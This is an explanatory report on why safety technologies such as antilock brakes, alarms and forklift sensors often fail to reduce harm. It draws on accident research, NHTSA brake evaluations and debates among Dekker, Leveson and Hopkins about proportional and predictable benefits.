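# Why safety technologies often fail to reduce harm in complex organisations

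## What is a safety technology, and when has it failed?

A safety technology is a device or piece of software that people adopt mainly to prevent accidents or limit the harm they cause. Antilock brakes, which resist skidding, are one example. Others are smoke alarms, hospital software that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses, and automated monitors on chemical plants or computer networks. Most of these technologies work in tests, but their record in use is mixed. Some have saved many lives. Others came into wide use while accidents or deaths stayed level, shifted elsewhere or rose. The standard example is antilock brakes, which did well on the test track but had little effect on fatal crashes.

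Everyday English blurs several terms this subject depends on, including "accident" and "harm". The notes for FHSU's *CSCI 441*, a university course in software engineering, give a usual definition of an accident as an unplanned event or sequence of events that results in death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. An insulin overdose is one example. Harm is the death, injury or damage itself. A technology can reduce harm without preventing accidents, as a seat belt does when it protects someone in a crash.

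A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as gas collecting in a kitchen before anybody strikes a match. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies decades of research on disasters to artificial intelligence, explains that engineers distinguish hazards from harm because they can design out a hazard, or bring it back under control, before anyone is hurt.

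The "system" in these definitions is a sociotechnical system: the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce the outcome. For a hospital infusion pump, this includes the nurse, the pharmacy, the staffing rota and the purchasing department as well as the pump. The idea goes back to the Tavistock Institute in London. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* (Carayon, Hancock and colleagues, 2015) recounts that researchers there initially wanted to improve the quality of working life.

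In this report, a safety technology has failed when harm across the whole system is no lower than it would have been without the technology. Counting accidents isn't enough to establish this, because the amount of activity can change. If traffic in a town doubles and road deaths hold steady, the average journey has become safer. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) therefore insist on accident rates for a particular activity over a common period. They give the example of aircraft carriers, which researchers often cite as models of reliable operation, even though the accident rate in carrier landings is relatively high compared with many other high-risk activities.

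### Reliable parts and safe systems

A care home might fit an alarm to its front door so that staff know when a confused resident walks out. For years the alarm works as designed, sounding every time the door opens, including for visitors, deliveries and nurses coming on shift. By the second month, staff no longer look up when they hear it. A resident could then walk out into traffic unnoticed, even though an engineer who tested the alarm would find nothing wrong with it.

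The alarm has perfect component reliability. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013), written for NASA's engineers, defines reliability as the probability that a part's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. System safety is freedom from harm when the whole system is in use, and inspecting the alarm cannot establish it. Leveson gives the example of a valve, whose reliability an engineer can determine by studying the valve, although the "safety of the valve" means nothing unless we specify what the valve connects to. Freedom from harm is a matter of degree. The international standard IEC 61508, quoted in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008), defines safety as freedom from "unacceptable" risk.

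American missile engineers learned the difference through accidents. Leveson recounts that in the 1950s, each designer on the Atlas and Titan programmes was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was specifically responsible for safety. Many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos during testing. The air force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so with unmanned missiles. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management.

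The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows this more clearly, because no part of it broke. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean touchdown, so their program shut the engines off, and the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the loss. Dulac and colleagues blame designers who had not accounted for every interaction between the two.

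Reliability and safety can conflict. Shutting a plant down at the first sign of trouble makes it safer but less reliable. An operator who ignores the written procedure because following it would cause an accident is unreliable by the engineering definition. Safety technologies still need to be reliable, since a door alarm with a flat battery doesn't protect anyone.

### Complicated and complex

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A parked airliner is complicated. No single person may understand all of its many parts, but mechanics can take it apart and put it together again, and engineers can in principle describe how every piece works. In service, the airliner becomes part of a complex system that includes tired crews, first officers who hesitate to contradict a captain, mechanics with different training,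 airlines under competitive pressure, and procedures that drift a little each year. These influences lie outside any engineering specification, and they affect one another.

*From complex social interventions to interventions in complex social systems* (2018) distinguishes complicated from complex systems by comparing sending a rocket to the moon, which is complicated, with raising a child, which is complex. Children and parents keep adjusting to each other, so the same action by a parent can have a different effect a month later. This adjustment explains the distinction better than the number of parts does. The Mars lander had no crew to adapt, yet its parts still interacted in a way that surprised its designers. A more thorough analysis could have found that interaction beforehand, and the finding would have remained valid. People who work with a new device, however, change what they do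 in response to it.

Properties that arise this way are called emergent because they appear only when the parts interact. A traffic jam is a familiar example, since nobody can find it by examining a single car. Kroll and colleagues describe an emergent property as one that is simple to describe at the level of the whole and needlessly difficult to describe at the level of the parts. Safety is emergent in this sense, which is why the care home could be unsafe even if its alarm was faultless.

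The crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 shows how slowly an emergent hazard can build. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The thread had worn away on a nut that travels along a large screw to set the angle of the tailplane. When the manufacturer launched the design in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the years, committees of regulators, manufacturers, subcontractors and airlines lengthened that interval. Dekker (2011) argues in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0* that each extension made sense to those who agreed to it, given the information they had, and that the danger came from their combined effect.

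Blaming complexity risks excusing everyone involved. Dekker himself reports that the official investigation also found many ordinary defects, including an access panel too small for the greasing job and widespread deficiencies in the airline's maintenance programme. Complexity does not make accidents impossible to prevent, either. Dulac and colleagues point out that a thorough hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accident, and that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

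### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose an organisation installs a safety technology, waits two years and counts as many injuries as before. People will say that it "didn't work", which could mean any of four things:

1. The device does not work.
2. The device works, but people do not use it as its designers intended.
3. The device works, and something offsets the gain or moves the harm elsewhere.
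4. The device works, and adds a harm of its own.

Flight 261 had a safety device that did not work when it was needed. A torque tube ran through the middle of the screw as a backup. The manufacturer knew of no fatigue problem with that design in over 95 million flight hours, but on this flight the tube failed too. The space shuttle Challenger also had a backup, a second rubber O-ring behind the first in a joint of its booster rocket, and the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Challenger also shows that the four outcomes can overlap. According to Dulac and colleagues, the second ring had encouraged the risk before it failed, by helping to persuade the decision makers that a cold-weather launch was survivable.

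The best documented case in this literature of a device that works but that people misuse is floor cleaner. Slips and falls are the leading cause of injury in American fast-food restaurants, and floors with more grip produce fewer slips. Many chains require enzymatic cleaners, which need cold water because hot water deactivates the enzymes. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) reports on a study of 36 restaurants, 25 of which used such cleaners. Of the employees using them, 62% said they mopped with warm or hot water. Among those using ordinary detergent, 98% used hot water. The staff using enzymatic cleaners were following a rule that is right for detergent but wrong for their product. They often worked night shifts with no manager present, in a trade where people seldom stay long. The researchers who ran the study recommended, among other things, a dispenser that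 supplies only cold water. Their survey does not show how many falls the hot water caused, but it does show how misuse can prevent a sound product from delivering its benefit.

Harm is harder to notice when it moves elsewhere, because the place where the device is installed does become safer. Carayon and colleagues mention changes to road layouts that move collision risk around the transport network. A council that rebuilds a dangerous junction may see crashes there fall by half and consider the work a success, while drivers who now avoid the junction crash on the next street. A gain can also be lost at the original site if people who feel better protected take more risks.

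Designers expect the last outcome least. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The builders had installed that piece as an additional safety feature. The damage came from the part being there at all, though one could fairly object that a part which breaks off has hardly "worked". Leveson's example of a pressure tank avoids this objection. Engineers can make a tank less likely to burst by raising the pressure it can withstand. The tank then ruptures less often, but a rupture at the higher pressure may cause worse losses.

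The four kinds of failure call for different remedies, so an organisation needs to know which one it faces. A better bench test may expose a device that does not work. To find misuse, somebody has to watch the job or ask about the water. To find harm that has moved, an evaluator has to count injuries well beyond the place of installation, and to find a new harm, the evaluator has to look for kinds of injury that nobody was recording before. Buying a more reliable version of the device helps only with the first problem.

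### When a study finds no effect

A fifth possibility is that the device reduced harm but the study was too small to show it. Serious accidents are rare, so chance alone can change their yearly count by a large proportion. If a company has ten serious injuries a year and installs a device that prevents one in five, the expected number falls from ten to eight. If the injuries are independent of each other, the difference between one year's count and the next has a standard deviation (the typical size of its chance variation) of about √(10 + 8), or 4.2, more than twice the real effect of two injuries. A conventional significance test requires a difference of roughly twice the standard deviation, so it would miss the effect more than nine times in ten. With a thousand injuries a year, the same device would prevent two hundred against a standard deviation of about 42, and the test would almost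 never miss the effect.

A study that finds no statistically significant effect has not shown that a safety measure does nothing. *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) makes this point with the title of a paper by Altman and Bland, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Slides from UTTRI (2018), a transport research institute at the University of Toronto, compare two studies of one road-safety measure, abbreviated to NSZ, that used the same data. One study did not find the measure associated with significant reductions in casualty rates, while the other called it effective and cost-effective. Their estimates were close, at a 6% reduction and a 9% reduction, but their 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, differed. The first study's interval ran from an 11% increase to a 23% reduction, so the study could not tell whether the measure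 worked. The second's ran from a 1% reduction to a 17% reduction.

A large enough study can provide real evidence that a safety device makes little difference, so not every disappointing result is a hidden success. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. In these tests, the researcher decides beforehand which effects would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out larger ones. A narrow confidence interval around zero is evidence that the device has little effect, while a wide one leaves the question open. Good results need the same caution because, as Carayon and colleagues note, a long run without injuries may reflect luck or the way a firm records injuries.

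### Who has studied the question

Most of the research on this subject comes from four fields, whose researchers often don't read each other's work. Safety engineers look for hazards in a design and try to remove or control them. Human factors researchers study how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines. *Safer Systems* (2021) lists the field's traditional remedies as training, better design and automation. Economists of regulation study whether a rule or a required device changed the number of deaths across a whole population, and at what cost. Sociologists of organisations study how budgets, deadlines and routines make a risk seem normal to the people taking it. Their two best-known schools disagree over whether a well-run organisation can avoid accidents in the most complex technologies.

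## Why did antilock brakes pass their tests and leave fatal crashes unchanged?

Engineers, psychologists and government statisticians have all studied antilock brakes, so the gap between the brakes' test results and their record on the road is unusually well measured. The brakes address the average driver's tendency to press the pedal too lightly or too hard in an emergency. Pressing too hard can lock the wheels, which then slide instead of turning. If the front wheels lock, the car carries straight on wherever the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin.

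An antilock system senses when a wheel is about to lock, releases the brake on that wheel so that it turns again, and then reapplies the brake, repeating the cycle many times a second. The driver has only to keep pressing firmly, and can steer while braking. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, describe this mechanism and evaluate its results for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. (ABS is the antilock system, and LTVs are light trucks and vans.)

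### The test track and the forecast

Between 1988 and 1991 NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with antilock brakes on all four wheels, each with the system on and off. No vehicle slewed sideways in 494 straight-line panic stops with the system on. With it off, the vehicles slewed in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery wet sealant, 11 times by more than 45 degrees. The test drivers also completed every curve and lane change while braking hard on wet surfaces with the system on. Stopping distances were typically 5% shorter with the system on dry concrete and 14% shorter on wet asphalt or concrete. On gravel they were 28% longer, because locked wheels plough up a heap of gravel that helps to stop the car.

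Forecasters expected a large benefit from antilock brakes. In 1986 the researcher Langwieder examined past crashes of cars without the brakes and predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, uses the term "engineering estimate" for this kind of figure, which assumes that drivers go on behaving exactly as before. Kahane and Dang warn that the track results came from expert drivers who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, and that none of the stops began with a vehicle that was already sliding.

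### The Munich taxis

Three researchers in Germany, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm, compared the forecast with real driving by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without antilock brakes. Random assignment prevented the drivers from choosing their own brakes, as private buyers do. German insurance data showed higher crash rates in cars with antilock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them.

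The two groups of taxis had no overall difference in crash rates, though those with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. The researchers also studied how the drivers behaved, and concluded that some paid less attention because they felt safer, or overestimated what the brakes could do. On snow and ice, drivers seemed to give up more caution than the brakes justified. But these observations date from 1985 and 1986, and the crash records from 1981 to 1983, so the observations cannot show what caused the earlier crashes.

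Harm can fall even if the number of crashes stays the same. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, points out that the crashes the brakes apparently added in Munich were milder than the ones they prevented. He concludes, as he had in his 1991 chapter, that the brakes probably reduced harm, but by less than forecast. Evans worked for General Motors, which sold the brakes, so he had an interest in this favourable reading.

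The Munich study could also have missed a modest benefit, because a taxi fleet has too few crashes to show one reliably. Suppose the taxis without antilock brakes had 760 crashes and the brakes prevented one in ten, so that the other group had 684. By the arithmetic used earlier for a company's injuries, that difference of 76 has a standard deviation of 38, so a conventional test would have only about an even chance of detecting the benefit. The Munich result is good evidence against a large effect on the number of crashes and weaker evidence against a modest one.

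### What happened on American roads

The larger data set came from the United States, where General Motors made antilock brakes standard on most of its cars in 1991 and 1992. From the 1994 model year, at least 55% of new cars had them. NHTSA's analysts compared models built just before the change with the same models built just after it. Raw crash counts would have been misleading because the older cars had spent longer on the road. The analysts therefore compared the counts with fatal collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes should hardly affect.

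Cars without antilock brakes had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes, in which a car rolls over or hits something fixed such as a tree, and 1,021 of the yardstick collisions. Cars with the brakes had 463 and 858. The ratio of run-off-road crashes to yardstick collisions was therefore 28% higher for cars with the brakes (0.540 compared with 0.422). Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a body funded by insurers, studied crashes from later years and also found a 28% increase. Congress had instructed NHTSA in 1991 to consider new braking standards, including antilock brakes. In 1996 the agency, which had these results, postponed any requirement indefinitely.

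Evans found another shift in harm, from collisions with the vehicle ahead to collisions with the vehicle behind. He used police records from five states on seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard in 1992. On wet roads, the cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase makes sense because a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room.

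Kahane and Dang's evaluation covers crashes from 1995 to 2007, a much larger set. These are their main estimates for passenger cars:

| Type of crash | Change with antilock brakes | 90% confidence bounds |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% | −4% to +2% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | +3% to +15% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +20% to +50% |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −20% to −5% |
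| Fatal at-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| All crashes, fatal or not | −6% | −8% to −4% |
| All at-fault collisions with other vehicles on wet, snowy or icy roads | −37% | −45% to −29% |

The narrow bounds on the top line show that the brakes make little difference to the number of fatal crashes. The near-zero total combines large effects in opposite directions. On slippery roads the brakes prevented more than a third of at-fault collisions with other vehicles, but fatal run-off-road crashes on the same kinds of road rose by a third.

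The brakes partly succeeded. They prevented about one crash in seventeen, and crashes with nonfatal injuries fell by roughly the same proportion. Kahane and Dang roughly estimated the yearly benefit at $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion, against a yearly cost of $6.5 billion for fitting the brakes to new vehicles. But the brakes didn't bring the reduction in deaths that the track tests had seemed to promise.

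### Three suspects

Drivers with better brakes may take more risks, an effect researchers call risk compensation. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a closed-course experiment that supports this explanation. People who had been told about the benefits of antilock brakes and had practised using them drove faster and braked later than a control group in ordinary cars.

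Mazzae and her co-workers looked for the same thing on public roads. They measured the speed of passing cars in Ohio with a laser gun and identified those with antilock brakes from their number plates. They found no significant difference in speed, although cars with antilock brakes had a higher average at every site. They then lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, with the antilock system working for only one of them. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) reports that the system had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The instruments were sensitive enough to detect differences between younger and older drivers.

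These experiments make it hard to blame ordinary speeding. They are less informative about snow and ice, where the Munich drivers seemed careless, because the roadside study covered only wet and dry pavement. It is also doubtful that drivers took more risks because of antilock brakes, since many in NHTSA's 1998 telephone survey did not know what the brakes did or whether their own car had them.

That ignorance could itself be dangerous. Drivers of ordinary cars had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which defeats an antilock system. The system also makes a noise and shakes the pedal when it works, and a startled driver may let go. From 1995 the agency, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign to teach people to "stomp, stay, and steer". The excess of run-off-road deaths then shrank from 28% to 9%, as one would expect if ignorance had caused much of it.

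British evidence partly supports this. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 car owners and received about 21,000 usable replies, covering 1,684 accidents. After they allowed for mileage and other differences, they found that men up to 55 with antilock brakes had about 16% fewer accidents than those without. Women with the brakes had about 18% more accidents and older men about 10% more, though neither increase was statistically significant. Among drivers with the brakes, those who knew more about the system had fewer accidents, but even the best-informed older men reported more than older men without it. Because the reply rate was only 26% and drivers reported their own accidents, the survey is limited evidence on its own.

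For a while, drivers' unfamiliarity with antilock brakes seemed to explain the increase in run-off-road crashes. Three American studies published between 2000 and 2002 no longer found a significant increase for cars, and safety officials concluded that the problem had faded as drivers learned. But each study covered only two or three years of crashes, and none accounted for airbags, which many models had gained at about the same time as antilock brakes. The analysts therefore credited the brakes with lives that airbags were saving. The increase was still there in thirteen years of data corrected for airbags. It was about as large in newer cars as in older ones, so early flaws in the equipment do not explain it.

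One possible explanation is that antilock brakes let panicking drivers steer off the road. Without antilock brakes, a driver who brakes hard and wrenches the wheel keeps going straight because the front tyres are sliding. NHTSA tested whether drivers with antilock brakes steer off the road by having them avoid a sudden obstacle in a driving simulator and on a track. Mazzae and colleagues report that some drivers steered too much but few of them left the road, and that antilock brakes significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement.

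Kahane and Dang suggest that some drivers with antilock brakes lost control by steering while braking hard. A tyre has a limited amount of grip to share between braking and turning. Hard braking on a wet road leaves little for turning, so even moderate steering can start the car sliding sideways. Antilock brakes stop a slide caused by locked rear wheels, but they usually can't correct one caused by steering. The crash records fit this explanation well. Fatal side impacts with fixed objects, where the car was probably already sliding sideways, rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. The explanation is still an inference from the pattern of crashes, since nobody observed these drivers losing control.

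The increase might also have come from carmakers making the same models sportier when they added antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang checked four groups of cars, including models that later dropped the brakes as standard equipment. In every group, run-off-road crashes on slippery roads were more common with the brakes, which makes that explanation unlikely. After fifteen years of research by their agency, they wrote that they were "still unable to provide a convincing explanation". The likeliest explanation is that misuse of the brakes caused much of the early increase and the limits of tyre grip cause some of what remains, but the evidence on tyre grip is thin.

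### The addition that worked

Electronic stability control directly counters sideways slides. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and when the two differ it brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power to bring the car back on course. Because it can act before the driver has noticed any danger, it depends much less on what the driver knows or does in a panic than an antilock system, which works only when the driver presses the brake pedal.

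NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found 36% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with stability control than in the same models with antilock brakes alone. Because the comparison cars already had antilock brakes, the two effects can be multiplied. Antilock brakes raise the risk to 1.09 times its original level, and stability control leaves 0.64 of that:

1 − (1.09 × 0.64) = 0.30

A car with both systems should therefore have about 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than a car with neither. The history of antilock brakes is one reason to doubt early estimates, and another is that the first cars with stability control were mostly expensive. Later data supported the estimate for cars. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, Kahane (2014) used crashes up to 2011 and 59 car models, including cheaper ones. He found a 38% reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes,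 excluding those that killed pedestrians or cyclists, with 95% bounds of 30% to 45%. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 60%. For light trucks and vans, single-vehicle crashes fell by 56%. The 2007 evaluation had found a larger reduction of 70%, but for run-off-road crashes, which are a slightly different category.

Stability control had no significant effect on deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, because in most of those crashes the driver had not lost control. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in 2015 and more than 7,000 over the five years. American rules have required stability control on all new cars since the 2012 model year. Because it uses the components of an antilock system, the rule also put antilock brakes into every new car, sixteen years after NHTSA had declined to require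 them.

### What stopping distance left out

A surrogate measure is a result that stands in for harm, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. Stopping distance and the angle at which a car slewed were both surrogates for crashes. Engineers measured both correctly, but it was a mistake to treat them as guides to every kind of crash. Stopping distance on a wet road is a good guide to whether a driver will hit the car in front, but a poor guide to whether the driver will hit a tree.

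The 1991 chapter gives a formula for the gap between a forecast and its result:

actual change = (1 + *f*) × engineering estimate

If *f* is 0, the device achieves the full forecast reduction. At −1 it achieves none of it, and below −1 it makes matters worse. In Munich, the forecast was a 10 to 15% reduction, but the number of crashes did not change, so *f* was −1. The chapter calls *f* "human behavior feedback", but *f* includes the effects of anything the test omitted, such as tyre grip and the car behind, so it cannot show that behaviour caused the gap. A low value is a reason to investigate the cause, but it does not prove that drivers became reckless.

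Crash counts from real roads can mislead too. An official who saw only that total crashes had fallen by 6% with antilock brakes might assume that deaths had fallen as much, when they had barely changed. Evans cites a Canadian analysis of insurance data in which cars with antilock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger, so insurers would have paid out about as much as before (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1).

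## Why do people expect a proportional and predictable benefit?

Before an organisation buys a safety technology, somebody usually estimates how much harm it will prevent. The usual forecast multiplies four numbers:

harm avoided = baseline harm × share the device addresses × effectiveness in tests × share of occasions on which people use it as designed

Take a company whose warehouses have 1,000 injuries a year. Forklift trucks hitting people account for 40% of them, and the company is considering a sensor that stops a truck when somebody steps in front of it. The sensor prevents half of these collisions in tests, and managers expect drivers to leave it switched on 90% of the time:

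1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 180

The company can therefore expect 180 fewer injuries a year, which leaves 820.

Regulators publish forecasts of this kind. In 2024 NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking, a road version of the forklift sensor, on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. It projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. In the rule document, NHTSA separately discusses the crashes that the brakes could address and the evidence that the brakes work, which correspond to two terms in the formula.

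A fairly small change elsewhere can cancel the gain. If injuries of every kind rise by 22% after the company fits the sensors, perhaps because the warehouses handle more goods or people take more risks, the total returns to 1,000 (820 × 1.22 ≈ 1,000). If a device removes a fraction *r* of all harm, a rise of *r* / (1 − *r*) cancels its benefit. That is just over 5% for a device that prevents 5% of injuries, and 100% for one that prevents half of them. A rise of 11 to 18% would cancel the 10 to 15% reduction that Langwieder forecast for antilock brakes.

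The 22% figure applies only when every kind of injury rises. If only forklift drivers become careless, the 220 forklift injuries that remain with the sensors would have to rise by 82%, back to 400, to cancel the gain.

The reason the company handled more goods also matters. If it would have handled 22% more anyway, it would have had 1,220 injuries without the sensors, so the sensors prevented 220. If managers sped up the work because they trusted the sensors, the sensors prevented no injuries overall, even though the injury count is 1,000 in both cases.

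### What has to stay the same

The forecast of 180 is right only if four premises hold:

1. People behave as they did before, and do as much of the risky activity.
2. Other protections stay as they were.
3. The device adds no hazard of its own.
4. The tests resemble use.

Together these support two beliefs. The proportionality assumption is that harm falls in proportion to the improvement in the device or the number of devices. The predictability assumption is that people can know a device's effect on harm in advance from its design and tests.

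Whether the benefit grows in proportion to the sensor's performance depends on behaviour, other protections and added hazards. If drivers always cancelled a third of the gain by driving faster, a sensor twice as good would still prevent twice as many injuries. But the benefit would not be proportional if drivers ignored a weak sensor and sped up once they trusted a good one, or if managers removed the painted walkways once the sensor seemed good enough to replace them. A new hazard can also make the benefit disproportionate. Suppose a sensor that prevents half of collisions in tests prevents 180 injuries a year, but sudden stops throw loads off the trucks and injure 30 people a year, however good the sensor is. The net benefit is 150 injuries avoided. A sensor that prevented every collision in tests would avoid a net 330, which is more than double.

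The resemblance between tests and use is a reason to expect a predictable benefit, but not a proportional one. If every sensor works half as well on a dusty warehouse floor as in the laboratory, the company will avoid 90 injuries instead of 180. The forecast was wrong, but a sensor twice as good would still prevent twice as many injuries, so the benefit is still proportional.

Predictability also depends on behaviour, protections and hazards, but these can change as long as the forecaster knows how. If she knew that faster work would raise every kind of injury by a tenth, she could multiply the remaining 820 by 1.1 and predict 98 fewer injuries instead of 180. But she could not have learned about that increase from tests of the sensor.

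Even if all four premises hold, the benefit depends on how a company adds devices. Fitting the sensor to twice as many trucks doubles the benefit, but adding a second sensor to the same truck does not, because it can prevent only the collisions that the first one misses. If each sensor stops half of the collisions, the pair stops three quarters only if they fail independently. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often accept manufacturers' small failure probabilities for components, multiply them, and dismiss the result as negligible. Those probabilities usually assume proper maintenance, which risk models seldom include.

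### One assumption can hold without the other

A town that floods to four metres gains nothing from a two-metre sea wall, and almost nothing from adding another metre. A wall a little over four metres high keeps the town dry. The benefit is not proportional to the height of the wall, but an engineer who knows how high the water comes can predict it.

Traffic jams are a more complicated example. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, notes that gridlock depends on the number of lanes, how many people want to travel at a given hour, and whether earlier jams have persuaded some of them to leave at another time. Yet she can explain why one Seattle highway jams every weekday at rush hour, and she argues that suitable tools can predict such jams.

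A benefit can also be proportional without being predictable. Suppose the forklift sensor halves injuries in warehouses with wide aisles and does nothing in those with narrow ones, and nobody has yet noticed that the aisles matter. If half the country's warehouses are of each kind and both kinds have similar numbers of injuries, the average reduction is 25%. Across many warehouses, fitting twice as many sensors prevents about twice as many injuries, but the manager of a particular warehouse can't tell whether to expect a large benefit or none.

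Even when a device works equally well everywhere, chance makes the number of injuries in any single organisation unpredictable. The company in the earlier example, whose device cut its expected serious injuries from ten a year to eight, would still have about a 28% chance of recording ten or more in the following year. If it did, its managers could easily conclude that they had wasted their money.

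### A debt to Newton?

Dekker and colleagues suggest that such expectations might come from a way of thinking inherited from Descartes and Newton. They argue that it now passes for common sense among people who work on safety. Three parts of it are relevant to safety devices.

Decomposition is the habit of explaining a whole by its parts. When a Trans World Airlines Boeing 747 crashed off New York, investigators looked for what they called the "eureka part", a broken component that would explain the whole crash. According to Dekker and colleagues, they never found one. Investigators often settle on a human component. Dekker and colleagues also cite Holden's count of American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, in which investigators blamed the flight crew in large part for 96% and named people as the only cause of 81%. The count doesn't measure how often those findings were wrong.

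Symmetry of cause and effect is the expectation that large effects have large causes. This expectation would explain why people judge an act more harshly when its consequences are worse. Dekker and colleagues offer the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as a counterexample. Foam had fallen from the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter instead of a threat to the flight. This simplified the paperwork, so the shuttles could fly again sooner. The decision was one among tens of thousands and looked no more dangerous than the others. Dekker and colleagues argue that in a complex system, a tiny difference at the start can become a huge one later, which "removes proportionality" between inputs and outputs.

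The idea that harm can be foreseen comes from the belief that someone who knew the position and motion of every particle, and the forces on them, could calculate the future. Dekker and colleagues see the same belief in negligence law, where the test is whether a person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and in traffic law. A typical traffic rule requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop before hitting an obstacle, so a driver who hits something was evidently going too fast.

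Dekker and his co-workers wrote about accident investigations, but the same habits of thought would also make a forecast seem safe. Someone who thinks in parts will test a sensor alone and multiply the result across the warehouse. Belief in symmetry makes it natural to expect a much better device to make work much safer, and belief in foreseeability makes it natural to think that enough testing will reveal the effect. Dekker and his co-workers concede that decision makers in complex systems can assess probabilities, though not certainties. This is a large concession, because a forecast of 180 fewer injuries describes what to expect on average and does not identify which accidents will happen.

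### The case against the Newtonian story

Newton's laws do not imply that large effects need large causes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the example of a finger on a trigger. Newton's third law implies that the trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force. It does not relate the force on the trigger to the death that follows. Hopkins was criticising a later book by Dekker, but his objection applies to the 2011 paper too, because it also describes cause and effect as "equal but opposite".

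Classical mechanics does not make practical prediction easy. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, points out that it can predict the path of one billiard ball very well, but that the calculations become unmanageable with ten or fifteen. A careful reading of physics would therefore not lead anyone to expect proportional and predictable effects from safety devices, though people may still think in the way Dekker and colleagues describe for other reasons.

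Leveson doubts that engineers think this way. Erik Hollnagel, another safety theorist, has also written that people tacitly expect causes to be in proportion to their effects, which Leveson calls a straw man. She says engineers judge the importance of an act by its consequences, since pressing the wrong button in a cockpit may be trivial or disastrous depending on what else is happening. In forty years she has never met an engineer who believed that anyone could foresee and prevent everything.

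She may well be right about what engineers believe, but their forecasts need not reflect those beliefs. An engineer can know that drivers adapt to better brakes and still leave adaptation out of a forecast because nobody has measured it. The forecast is then right only if drivers do not adapt. Another explanation for why such forecasts persist, plainer than Newton, is that officials who have to justify a rule and managers who have to justify a purchase need a number, and they can get one from the test results.

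Hopkins's further objection concerns what investigators mean by a cause. Writing for a volume in honour of James Reason, he accuses Leveson of confusing Reason's "Swiss cheese" model with a much older picture of accidents as a row of falling dominoes. Reason's model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the rest. In Reason's model, the next defence normally holds when one fails, so no single failure is sufficient for the accident, but each is necessary because the accident would not have happened without it.

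Hopkins concludes that people can prevent accidents without predicting the future. Investigators need only find out how people could have prevented the last accident and make changes that reduce the likelihood of similar ones. This is a good answer to Dekker's doubts about investigations, and it may be all a safety officer needs to choose what to fix, but it doesn't make a technology's benefit predictable. If an investigator establishes that a sensor would have saved a particular worker, the company still doesn't know how many other workers it would save or what drivers will do once they have it.

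Forecasting requires a different kind of cause, the statistical kind, which Hopkins mentions in a footnote. Smoking is a statistical cause of lung cancer because it raises the rate of the disease among smokers, although many never get it. Researchers can use this to predict how likely smokers are to get the disease, but not whether any one of them will. A company could establish a similar statistical effect for forklift sensors, but only by studying many warehouses that use them.

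### Designed systems and undesigned people

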